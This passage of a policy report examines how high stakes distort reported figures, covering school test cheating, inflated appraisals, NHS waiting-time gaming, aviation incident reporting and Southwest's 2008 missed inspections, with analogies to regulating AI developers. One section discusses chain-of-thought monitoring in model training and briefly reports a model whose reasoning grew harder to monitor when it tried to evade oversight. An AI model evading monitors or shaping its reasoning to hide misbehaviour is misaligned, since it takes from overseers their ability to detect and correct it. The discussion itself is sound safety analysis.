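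Other responses to the policy are harder to defend. Jacob found that teachers placed more children in special education, held some back before the rules required it, and took time away from science and social studies. Jacob and Levitt separately estimated that school staff cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms a year, and that the frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Cheating at that rate could not produce most of Chicago's citywide gain of 0.3 standard deviations. Most of the gain seems to have come from real but narrow learning and greater effort, and a smaller part from fraud.

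### Staff appraisals

A gap between scores on two different school tests could be due to their content. Staff appraisals allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the rating form the same and change only the purpose that raters have in mind. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies that did this, with a total sample of 57,775. In each study, some raters scored people for an administrative purpose such as pay or promotion, and others scored them for research or to help staff develop.

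Ratings for administrative purposes were 0.25 standard deviations higher on average (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38), or 0.32 higher after correcting for the unreliability of such ratings. Three studies supplied 92 per cent of the sample, so Jawahar and Williams weighted every study equally. Weighting by size would have raised the uncorrected figure to 0.40. Results varied across studies far more than chance would explain, and a few studies found lower administrative ratings.

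The corrected difference was largest where raters had to live with the consequences. It was 0.41 in real workplaces but 0.09 in laboratories, 0.40 when managers rated subordinates but 0.09 when subordinates rated managers, and 0.50 when the raters worked in organisations but 0.22 when they were students. Some of these groups contain only six or eight studies, but all three comparisons fit the pattern. The pattern is a reason to distrust any laboratory experiment that finds people report honestly under threat of a penalty.

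The 0.32 difference may not all be distortion, because nobody knew what rating the employees really deserved. Managers may be too generous when pay depends on the rating, or too harsh when they want somebody to improve. Even if all the error lies in the administrative ratings, adding a third of a standard deviation to everybody's score would not change how employees rank. The ratings lose diagnostic value only if managers inflate some people's more than others'.

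The evidence on whether stakes make ratings less informative is mixed. Jawahar and Williams cite an earlier analysis of job interviews, in which interview results had a correlation of 0.47 with later ratings made for research and 0.36 with those made for administrative purposes. One would expect this if stakes make ratings less informative. A similar analysis of intelligence tests found the reverse, with correlations of 0.57 for research ratings and 0.83 for administrative ones, although the second figure came from only 10 studies and 581 people. Stakes evidently raise ratings, but it is less certain how much information they destroy.

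### A second test that nobody needs to pass

Klein and colleagues did not want Texas to give up testing or accountability. They suggested that states periodically check the gains with an outside test, a procedure known as audit testing. The state could keep its high-stakes test and use the audit to decide how much to trust the high-stakes scores. They also proposed one set of measures for decisions about individual students and a separate set, using sampling and outside administrators, for decisions about schools.

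Texas had already tried something like an audit. In 1999 the state education agency gave a national test to a sample of students, who scored slightly above the national average in most subjects. But each school chose which of its classes took part, and the agency did not publish the same students' average TAAS scores, so nobody could tell whether the schools had sent their best classes. A useful audit needs an outsider to choose the sample, and it must report both results for the same people.

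For AI agents, an audit of a sample of near misses in the developer's records could serve the same purpose as NAEP in Texas. To keep the sample low-stakes, the regulator would have to promise not to fine anybody for what the auditor found in it. The regulator might then learn of a serious violation and have to leave it unpunished, or at least prove it from other evidence.

The promise would also be hard to keep. Jawahar and Williams warn employers against collecting ratings "for research" and then using them to set pay, which they call a one-time solution at best and dishonest at worst. Even NAEP did not stay entirely outside the accountability system. According to Education Next, the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal law that extended high-stakes testing to every state, required states to consider NAEP scores along with their own. NAEP is still fairly safe from pressure because it gives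 no results for individual schools. For the same reason, it could show Texas that something was wrong with its scores but not which schools were responsible. Regulators of frontier AI cannot easily protect their data in this way, because there are so few developers that any sample detailed enough to be useful would identify the company.

### Keeping chain of thought out of training rewards

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers use monitoring software to search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour.

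In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they recommend that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. If graders rewarded or penalised the reasoning, training would change how the model writes it, and monitors would learn less from it about what the model was doing. The task score is like the TAAS, and the chain of thought is like NAEP. Training a model towards a score can narrow what it learns, much as preparing a class for a familiar exam does.

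OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The company evaluates it during training and before release. In a July 2025 position paper, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere called the chance to monitor models this way new and fragile. Not grading the reasoning may not be enough to preserve that chance. TNW (2026) reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI describes this as an open research priority.

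OpenAI has also broken its own rule by accident. Its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* disclosed earlier in 2026 that graders had seen the chain of thought in a limited part of the training of some released models. OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that it had reduced monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis. An earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, had found that reinforcement learning at current scales did not appear to reduce monitorability much, but it studied reinforcement learning in general and does not settle what would happen if graders routinely scored the reasoning. The public learned of the accident because OpenAI announced it, and outsiders without access to the training runs would have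 had little chance of discovering it.

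## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals: better performance and distorted figures

In Texas, a second test with no consequences cast doubt on most of the gains that schools reported. English hospitals also came under heavy pressure to improve a published number, but a second set of records mostly confirmed the improvement. Their case is evidence against the view that penalties always ruin an indicator.

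The tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, so people who need a non-emergency operation, such as a hip replacement, have to queue. In the early 1990s some waited over two years. In 2000 the government told hospitals in England that by March 2001 nobody should be waiting more than 18 months for admission. It then lowered the maximum in steps to six months by the end of 2005.

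From 2001 to 2005 the government also published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one grade. According to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a trust that missed a few key targets risked a zero, and its chief executive risked being fired. A three-star trust earned more freedom from central control. Bevan and Hood compared the system to Soviet production targets, and it became known as "targets and terror".

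The official number of patients in England who had been waiting more than nine months fell from 185,000 in March 1998 to 41 in March 2005.

### England and Scotland

The official number would have fallen whether hospitals were treating people sooner or hiding their waits. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland to find out which. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999, when the UK government gave Scotland control of its own. Scotland kept a maximum wait of 12 months, but it did not publish waits for individual hospitals or threaten their managers. Propper and colleagues calculated the change in the share of patients with long waits in each country after 2000, and subtracted the Scottish change from the English one. This assumes that English waits would otherwise have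 changed as Scottish waits did, which is plausible because the two had moved together before 1999.

They made the comparison with three sets of data: the published waiting lists, the same lists with the patients Scotland had left off added back, and discharge records. Hospitals complete a discharge record for each patient they treat, and neither government used these records to check hospitals against the targets. The table gives the estimated fall in England relative to Scotland, in percentage points.

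| Patients waiting at least | Published lists | Lists with Scotland's omitted patients | Discharge records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.1 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| 9 months | 4.1 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 12 months | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

The discharge records, which nobody had a reason to manipulate to meet the targets, show almost the same falls as the published lists. The falls are roughly 20 per cent of the original share for six-month waits and 60 per cent for twelve-month waits. Part of the effect comes from Scottish waits getting longer, but waits in Wales and Northern Ireland got longer too, so England probably avoided a general deterioration.

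Higher staff numbers accounted for some of the difference. When Propper and colleagues controlled for them, the estimates from the published lists shrank by between a third and a half. They also could not separate the effect of the tightening targets from the effects of the threat to managers' jobs or the attention to individual hospitals.

Discharge records show that the official lists made waiting times in English hospitals look better than they were. The share of patients waiting nine months or more fell to 0.1 per cent on the lists, but never below 4.4 per cent in the discharge records. One likely reason is that a hospital could restart the official clock when a patient turned down a date, and stop it while a patient was too ill or otherwise unavailable, whereas the discharge records counted every day from the decision to admit.

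Scotland's published lists were much less accurate, although no Scottish manager's job depended on them. They excluded patients who had missed or postponed an admission and those whose cases doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 these patients made up 28 per cent of the 109,000 people waiting. Between 1997 and 2004, an average of 0.1 per cent of Scottish patients on the published lists had waited a year or more, compared with 11.7 per cent when the excluded patients are counted. Propper and colleagues suspect that one reason for leaving them out was to hide the long waits. Hospitals had not recorded how long many of these patients had been waiting, and such records probably improve once somebody outside takes an interest in them. Deming's argument about fear leaves out this benefit of accountability.

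### Care that nobody was measuring

A hospital could have shortened its queue by neglecting other patients. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) tested for this. Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait fell by 55, while the quarter of patients treated soonest waited about a day longer. English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients, with no detectable change in emergency admissions or length of stay. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points, against an average of 1.7 per cent, and the death rate after heart attacks fell by 2.1 points, against an average of 15.8 per cent.

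Patients also did not pile up just below the maximum wait. The government lowered the maximum every year, so a manager who let people wait just under 12 months would have had many patients over the limit when it fell to nine.

Propper and colleagues found some manipulation of the lists. They compared English hospitals by the share of patients who would breach the target by the end of the quarter if not treated. Each quarter, a hospital near the top of this range admitted about 400 more patients than one near the bottom (the average hospital admitted about 4,000), suspended about 70 more from the list and removed about 180 more. Hospitals have good reasons to remove some patients, such as those who have died or been treated elsewhere, and Propper and colleagues concluded that the extra suspensions and removals either reflected better management or were too rare to affect patients' health overall.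 Still, 250 extra suspensions and removals are a lot beside 400 extra admissions. The team could not trace these patients and accepted that some may never have had hospital treatment, so death rates among treated patients cannot show whether they were harmed.

Hospitals could also shorten official waits by adding patients to the list later. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and co-authors covering 2006 to 2009, when official waits fell sharply but the total time patients spent waiting in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before joining the list. Propper and colleagues studied earlier years, so this finding does not overturn their result, but it suggests that the official wait became a poorer guide to how long patients actually waited as the limit got tighter.

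### Eight minutes and four hours

From 1996, ambulance services in England were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. After the target began to count towards star ratings, the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent within a year. The Welsh ambulance service had the same target without the ratings, and stayed at about 50 per cent. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), which describes this improvement, also collects evidence of gaming, much of it from inspectors and auditors.

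But inspectors found that a third of the English ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. When times are recorded accurately, the number of responses falls gradually from one minute to the next. These trusts had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had recorded responses of between eight and nine minutes as taking eight. Trusts also differed in when they started the clock and in how many emergency calls they treated as life-threatening, from fewer than 10 per cent at some to more than 50 per cent at others. Taking a minute off some response times probably can't explain all of the improvement, but nobody audited the times systematically, so the size of the effect is unknown.

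Hospital emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004. Patients were also more satisfied, so at least part of the improvement was real. However, the official figure for 2004–05 was 96 per cent within four hours, while only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been dealt with in that time. Some patients may have misjudged the time, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 19 percentage points.

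Bevan and Hood list several ways in which hospitals helped the figure along:

- They brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which the government was measuring performance.
- They kept patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours, which also kept those ambulances from other emergencies.
- For a related target on finding patients a bed, they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

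Most of these tactics did not require anybody to write down a false time.

The worst case was an eye clinic in Bristol. It met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 people lost their sight over two years as a result. The harm came to light through clinical incident forms, which staff fill in when something goes wrong. Hospitals keep such records mainly for learning, but here they revealed harm that the target figure hid. The case also shows how Propper and colleagues and Bevan and Hood can both be right, since 25 people going blind does not affect a national death rate.

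### Stafford

A public inquiry blamed targets in part for one of the worst scandals in the history of the NHS, the appalling neglect of many patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, between 2005 and 2009. Robert Francis led two inquiries, which reported in 2010 and 2013. Parallel Parliament's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010), which reproduces a Commons debate, quotes his finding that managers and front-line staff had been led to believe they could lose their jobs over missed targets. The pressure was "sometimes detrimental to good care" in the emergency department. His first report also found persuasive evidence of attempts to fabricate records, according to extracts published by Health Policy Insight. Helene Donnelly, a nurse at the hospital, said two senior nurses often demanded that she or her colleagues change patients' discharge times to avoid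 breaching the target, National Health Executive reported.

Francis did not treat the targets as the whole explanation. The department was also chronically short of doctors and nurses. According to HFMA's *The Francis report*, the second inquiry found that the main cause was the trust board's failure to listen to patients or correct what was wrong, partly because it focused on national waiting targets. Other hospitals faced the same targets without a comparable disaster.

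The regulator should have noticed the problem, but it relied too much on trusts' assessments of themselves, according to The Independent's *Mid Staffs inquiry*. Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013) recounts that death rates helped to reveal the problem, but that it came to light mainly because patients and their families persisted. They had seen the neglect themselves, and the trust could not edit their accounts.

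Kmietowicz (2013) reports in *Organisations not individual people are to blame, says Francis* that Francis declined to single out individuals and said, much as just-culture writers do, that a focus on blame would perpetuate concealment. But he also wanted more outside scrutiny of hospitals, including a specialist corps of inspectors.

### Which figures survived

The figures for long waits for operations remained the most reliable. Hospitals distorted them somewhat, but a patient who has waited 14 months knows how long she has waited, and so does the family doctor who referred her. The hospital also records the dates for other purposes. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of them, and after checks at 55 trusts they concluded that errors had not undermined the national trends.

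Ambulance times were distorted more often, with a third of trusts altering them. A man having a heart attack does not notice whether help took seven minutes or nearly nine, and the ambulance service usually has the only record. The four-hour figure is somewhere between the two in how easily it can be checked, because patients know roughly how long they waited. The auditors and inspectors used different methods, so the two rates of cheating aren't strictly comparable, but their order is consistent with people cheating less when somebody else can contradict them.

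Targets only work if somebody checks the reported figures. Most of the evidence of gaming emerged haphazardly, and Bevan and Hood describe an "audit hole" that suited a government keen to announce success. They did not want to abolish targets, since nobody would want to return to waits of over 18 months. They proposed an independent body that would check the data, visit hospitals, and leave some uncertainty about how and when it would measure performance.

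A near miss usually leaves no victim to complain, so an auditor has much less to check the count against. Some organisations will report anyway. In 2000 St George's hospital in London twice drew attention to bad runs of results in its own heart and lung transplant programme, and voluntarily suspended it. Bevan and Hood call such organisations "saints", and worry that under "targets and terror" they will learn that honesty harms them and start to behave like the rest.

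People outside an AI developer can check some of its safety data, just as patients know how long they waited for an operation. If a regulator penalises developers for taking too long to tell customers about an intrusion, a developer cannot easily understate the delay, because the customers know when they were told. But usually nobody outside the company sees an agent's blocked attempt to open a password file.

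## Aviation: reporting systems that limit punishment

Aircraft in the United States may not normally fly faster than 250 knots below 10,000 feet. Suppose a passenger falls ill during an airliner's descent and the captain, busy dealing with it, forgets to slow down. Nobody is harmed, but she has broken a federal regulation. Unless a controller happens to be watching her speed, nobody outside the airline will know. Other captains may be forgetting at the same point in the descent, and the regulator can't find out unless somebody reports it.

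Since 1975, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has repeatedly given up some of its power to punish people like this captain in return for information. What it gives up depends on whether the information goes to NASA, goes to an airline committee or comes from the aircraft's recorder.

### Reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into high ground on its approach to Washington, and 92 people died. The crash led to the first American reporting system, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by an official of the Danish aviation regulator (Christensen, 2007). The FAA launched the system in April 1975 and by August had handed the job of receiving and analysing reports to NASA, because it expected to learn more if another agency kept the reporters anonymous.

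Our captain can file online with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA staff check whether a report describes a crime or an accident. They pass on both kinds with the reporter's name attached, sending crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. Her report describes neither. Staff can call her with questions using the contact details on a strip of the form, but then they date-stamp the strip, return it to her and keep no copy. They also delete anything else that could identify her or the people she mentions.

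According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 per cent of reports reach the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) database. For those that do, researchers can read the reporter's account and an analyst's coding of the event, without the details that would identify the reporter.

NASA will not give the FAA anything that identifies the person who filed a report. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, also bars the FAA from using a report "or information derived therefrom" in any enforcement action, except for accidents and crimes.

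The FAA may still learn about the pilot's speed from someone else, such as a controller. It can then find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she proves, with the stamped strip, that she reported to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found a violation against her in the previous five years. Because the finding stands even when the FAA waives the sanction, a pilot can in effect use the waiver only once in five years.

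The waiver covers less than Marx would have protected, since he wanted to punish only recklessness and worse. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, agreed that an airman's conduct was not deliberate but was not inadvertent either, so he lost the waiver. A pilot who speeds on purpose still gets anonymity from NASA, however, and loses only the waiver, which matters only if the FAA catches him some other way.

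The incentive here differs from the one in the earlier model of self-reporting, because reporting to NASA does not make a pilot more likely to be caught, and it spares her the penalty if she is. A purely selfish pilot would therefore file whenever there was any chance that somebody had noticed the violation. This weakens the FAA's deterrence, though the finding of a violation and the five-year limit preserve part of it.

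Limiting punishment also affects which events pilots report. They have the most to gain by reporting events that others saw, so the database probably overrepresents those events. Researchers can use it to learn how captains come to forget the speed limit, but not how often they do.

### Reports to a committee at the airline

If her airline has an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the captain can report there too, and the airline can forward a copy to NASA. The regulator does see this report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), each report goes to a committee of an airline manager, an FAA inspector and, where there is a union, a union representative. The committee looks for a decision all its members can accept, but if they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides.

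What the FAA may do afterwards depends on what sort of event it was:

| Event | What the FAA may do |
|---|---|
| Honest error, and the reporter completes any retraining the committee asks for | Take no action against her |
| Reckless or intentional violation, or a reporter who does not complete the retraining | Start its own investigation from basic facts such as the date, flight number and apparent violation, without using the rest of the report or the committee's interviews |
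| Apparent crime, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate falsification | Use the whole report and the interviews as evidence, and refer the case to the police |

The middle row is close to use immunity with derivative use allowed. The FAA can't use the captain's account against her, but it knows which flight to investigate. Reports in the bottom row get no immunity, and the airline may also use them to discipline staff. In other cases, the airline may discipline staff only on the basis of information it obtained independently.

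The programme also puts pressure on pilots to report, because a colleague on the same flight may do so. If the first officer's report mentions that the captain was speeding and she has not filed one, the committee can invite her to. If she ignores the invitation, the FAA will be told of her possible violation.

ASAP protects employees much more than it obliges the airline to act. If the committee recommends a checklist reminder to slow down at 11,000 feet, for example, the airline may adopt, change or decline it, but must record the reason. If a report reveals a violation by the airline itself, the FAA may handle it under a separate self-disclosure programme, which was at the centre of the Southwest Airlines scandal of 2008. Any party, including the airline, may leave ASAP at any time.

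### Flight data that the airline keeps

Aircraft record data such as speed whether or not the captain reports anything. In a Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme, an airline collects digital data from routine flights and searches them for worrying events. The rule protecting these data, 14 CFR 13.401, came into force in November 2001. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the airline keeps the data on individual flights. To qualify for protection, it needs FAA approval for its plan and must send the agency summary statistics, such as the average maximum rate of descent on approach to each airport for each type of aircraft. It must also tell the agency about each corrective action. In return, the FAA promises not to use the data or the summaries in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

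Airlines and pilots' associations warned that they would stop taking part in the programme unless a regulation protected them, and Congress told the FAA to propose such protection. The FAA's proposal in 2000 would have ruled out punitive enforcement but let the agency use the programme's data in remedial enforcement, which is meant to correct a problem. The airlines and associations said that this would destroy the programme, and the FAA dropped the remedial use.

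The FAA kept the right to act on anything it learned by other means. If the summaries suggest that an airline's crews approach one airport too fast, the FAA can send inspectors there and act on what they see. It can also withdraw approval from an airline that fails to correct a problem, though the airline loses protection only for data it obtains after the withdrawal.

FOQA comes closer to counting every event than any system that depends on voluntary reports, because the recorder collects data automatically. But each airline chooses which data to collect and defines its own events, and the FAA promised not to prescribe them. Commenters pointed out that airlines' definitions differed. The FAA replied that it had a statistical method to account for this when combining their figures.

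### Requests from the press and the courts

Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations lets the FAA withhold reports from anyone who makes a freedom-of-information request, including a journalist who hears about speeding at the airline. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected*, the agency must first find that people provide this type of information voluntarily, that it helps the agency do its safety work, and that disclosing it would make them less willing to provide it. Part 193 does not protect the same facts if they reach the FAA by another route.

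The Code of Federal Regulations' *Will the FAA ever disclose information that is designated as protected* lists the exceptions to this protection. The FAA may publish anonymised summaries to explain why it wants to change a rule. It may also release protected information to correct an unresolved danger, or to carry out a criminal investigation or prosecution. If someone subpoenas a protected report, the FAA consults the submitter and releases the report only if both agree or a court orders it.

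However, a lawyer suing an airline does not need the FAA's copy, because the lawyer can demand the airline's own ASAP database and flight data before trial. AVweb's *FOQA*, an article on the legal obstacles to these programmes, lists civil lawsuits among the airlines' main worries. American courts have disagreed about whether to protect ASAP reports.

In December 1995 an American Airlines flight hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Lawyers for the victims' families asked for the airline's ASAP reports. In 1997 a federal district court in Florida held that a qualified privilege protected them. The court reasoned that pilots would report less if their accounts could be disclosed in lawsuits, and that this would harm the public. Unlike an absolute privilege, a qualified one can be set aside by a court if the other side's need for the material is great enough.

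In August 2006 a Comair flight in Lexington, Kentucky, took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 people died. In the litigation that followed, Comair argued that reports from its Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) were privileged, but in 2008 a federal district court in Kentucky refused to recognise the privilege. The court reasoned that Congress had already considered how to protect voluntary safety reports and had restricted disclosure by the FAA, and it declined to add a privilege that Congress had not created. A later statute, described in FAA slides, limits release of such reports under the freedom-of-information law, so it does not settle whether they are privileged in lawsuits.

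Neither ruling binds other courts, so an airline cannot tell its pilots which one a judge will follow. Suppose one of the airline's planes crashes after approaching an airport too fast. The captain's old report will not harm her, but it might help to prove that the airline knew about the problem and did nothing. This is Arlen's perverse effect again, but the victims' families also have a strong claim to the report, since it may be their only way to show that the crash was avoidable.

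### Denmark

Denmark provides the best evidence on what happens to reporting when the rules change, because it first lost confidentiality and then restored it by law. Danish pilots used to send the regulator reports that had no protection from the press or prosecutors. Christensen recounts that in 1997 the freedom-of-information law forced the regulator to disclose their contents. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped passing the regulator supplementary information. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

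Christensen doesn't mention any change in the penalties at that time, so publicity was probably the cause.

By 2000 the Danish aviation industry was worried that air traffic controllers were not reporting cases in which aircraft had come too close together. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary that draws on a Danish air traffic investigator's account, attributes this to controllers' fear of sanctions, especially if they were partly to blame. Parliament voted unanimously to change the law, and the new system began in August 2001. Pilots, controllers and mechanics who report an event within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline over it. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or the use of drink or drugs. It is an offence to leak a report or to fail to file one.

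If a controller's report shows that he is no longer competent, his employer can still retrain him or take him off duty, but not as a punishment. As in ASAP, staff also have to consider what others will report. If a pilot reports a dangerous situation that a controller created, the controller is protected from punishment only if he reports it too.

Denmark's regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper the country presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. About 2,500 of them (69 per cent) concerned flight operations, an increase of more than 75 per cent over the old system. About 870 (24 per cent) came from air traffic control and were mostly of a type that nobody had reported before. The increase lasted, and Christensen gives an average of 3,700 reports a year up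 to March 2007.

The paper does not give the number of reports before the law. If 2002 was typical, a rise of over 75 per cent implies at most about 1,400 flight reports a year under the old system. How much the law achieved also depends on which earlier years Denmark used for comparison. If reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law changed, a rise of 75 per cent would have brought them back to only 88 per cent of that level, so for flight reports the law may mostly have repaired the damage of 1997. The growth in air traffic reports looks more like a real gain.

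Even that gain can't all be due to protection, because reporting became compulsory on the day the protection began, and the regulator gave each profession a list of events it had to report. A system that fined people for not reporting and offered no immunity might also have produced more reports, though probably less candid ones.

### The European rule

Other European countries had the same problem. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, complained of a "don't get caught" culture, Moxon reported in the magazine *Flight International*. Eurocontrol wanted laws to protect controllers from unwarranted prosecution. It cited a 1998 incident at Amsterdam in which a Delta Air Lines crew had to abandon a take-off in poor visibility because they saw another aircraft ahead. A 2003 EU directive then called for a system like Denmark's in every member state, and Regulation 376/2014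 later replaced the directive.

Article 16 of the regulation protects both the people who report and the people they mention. Member states must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that they know about only from a report made under the regulation. If a state brings disciplinary or administrative proceedings, it may not use the report against those people. Employers may not penalise them over the report either.

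These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable harm or seriously compromises safety. This threshold is much closer to Marx's than the American waiver's is. A pilot who is careless but not reckless would usually keep the protection.

The regulation's ban on proceedings does not override national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still be able to act in a country where negligently endangering an aircraft is a crime. Denmark had dealt with this by writing immunity from prosecution into its own law.

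### More reports, better fixes, fewer accidents

The argument for these systems is that protection brings in more reports, the reports lead to better fixes, and the fixes prevent accidents. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last.

Denmark's experience supports the claim that protection increases reporting, and the fall in reporting after 1997 is stronger evidence than the rise after 2001. The American airlines' threat to leave FOQA is weaker evidence, because they were bargaining at the time. Fear is also not the only thing that keeps people from reporting. Christensen lists other obstacles, including not knowing the system exists, finding it hard to use and getting nothing out of it. A SKYbrary article on American airlines describes substantial under-reporting by groups other than pilots, although mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can use the same protected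 channels. Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, argues that people report only if they believe something will come of it.

The results of reporting vary. Danish reports in the first two years showed many possible runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle strays onto a runway. The regulator found that the problem mostly involved leisure flying and was concentrated at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Accident statistics would probably never have revealed this. The regulator ran a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9.

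The increase in 2003 probably means the campaign made people report more. The later fall is better evidence that incursions declined than a fall in reports usually is, because both the pilot and the controller had to report an incursion, and total reports did not drop sharply. But nobody compared the airport with one that had no campaign.

*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European airline pilots and found that opportunities to learn were often missing, especially where a pilot's poor decision had caused the incident. Confidential reporting helped. How often pilots reported also depended on the type of mistake. So even a protected system can be weakest on errors of judgement, which are hard to fix with a new checklist.

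The evidence that these fixes prevent accidents is the weakest of all. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) credits voluntary reporting with a significant contribution to the safety record of American airlines. That is plausible, but airlines also got better aircraft, warning systems and training during the decades when the programmes spread.

Accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison to show whether reporting programmes reduce them. Suppose that airlines have one fatal accident in every two million flights, and that a reporting programme cuts the rate by a quarter. An airline with 500,000 flights a year would expect 2.5 fatal accidents in ten years without the programme and 1.9 with it. Nobody could distinguish that difference from chance. Researchers would have to pool data from many airlines and account for the likelihood that those that joined early were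 already more careful.

Recorder data could provide a better test. An airline could count how often its crews exceeded 250 knots below 10,000 feet before and after it introduced the checklist reminder, and crews' fear of punishment would not affect the count. The FAA says that one purpose of FOQA is to follow up on corrective action. But the airline holds the data on individual flights, and the summaries it sends to the FAA are confidential. According to SKYbrary, the FAA also protects individual airlines' reporting figures, so an outsider studying voluntary reporting in the United States has to rely on ASRS alone. The public therefore depends on the FAA to notice when an airline collects reports and does nothing about them.

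## Southwest Airlines in 2008: a self-disclosure programme and regulatory capture

While ASAP protects the pilots and mechanics who report their own mistakes, the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program protects the airline. An airline that finds it has broken a safety rule can tell the FAA, fix the problem and receive a letter of correction instead of a fine.

Scovel (2008), then inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), explained the self-disclosure rules to a House committee in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*. His office audits the FAA. The violation must not look intentional or suggest that the airline is unfit to operate. The airline must stop the violation immediately, report it before the FAA learns of it some other way, and propose a comprehensive fix with a schedule and a follow-up audit. In 2007 the FAA's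 principal inspector for an airline could accept and later close a disclosure without asking a manager.

### Forty-six aircraft

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. An airline that misses a check must ground the aircraft at once, and an FAA inspector who learns of the missed check must make sure that it does.

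Southwest discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had missed the inspections, and told its principal maintenance inspector at the FAA the next day. By its final count, 46 aircraft had made 61,224 flights beyond the limit over as long as nine months, carrying an estimated 6 million passengers. The inspector did not ground the aircraft but encouraged Southwest to use the disclosure programme, and on 19 March it filed a report stating that the violation had stopped. Southwest officials later said that he had given them verbal permission to keep flying. The aircraft made 1,451 flights between the discovery and 23 March, when Southwest said it had finished the inspections. Five of the aircraft had cracks, including one crack 4 inches long.

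On 22 March one of the principal inspector's subordinates saw a mechanic at Chicago's Midway airport repairing a crack on an aircraft. The aircraft had flown the day before, and he believed it was one that Southwest had reported. He and a colleague objected. Shortly after one of the two began raising concerns with managers, the FAA received an anonymous complaint about him, which the principal inspector said a Southwest representative had sent. The FAA took the man off his oversight duties for five months while it investigated the complaint, which was never substantiated.

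In April 2007, the FAA's own reviewers concluded that the principal inspector had condoned the flights, and the agency moved him to another office. He later admitted that he should have grounded the aircraft, but said he had felt that grounding them "would have negative consequences for the FAA". The agency did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November.

The inspectors took their complaint to Congress, and the House transportation committee held a hearing on 3 April 2008. Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses* quotes Nicholas Sabatini, the FAA's head of safety, apologising for "the completely unacceptable situation". By then the FAA had proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million. In March 2009 the airline settled for $7.5 million, or about $120 for each flight beyond the limit.

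### How the programme came to serve the airline

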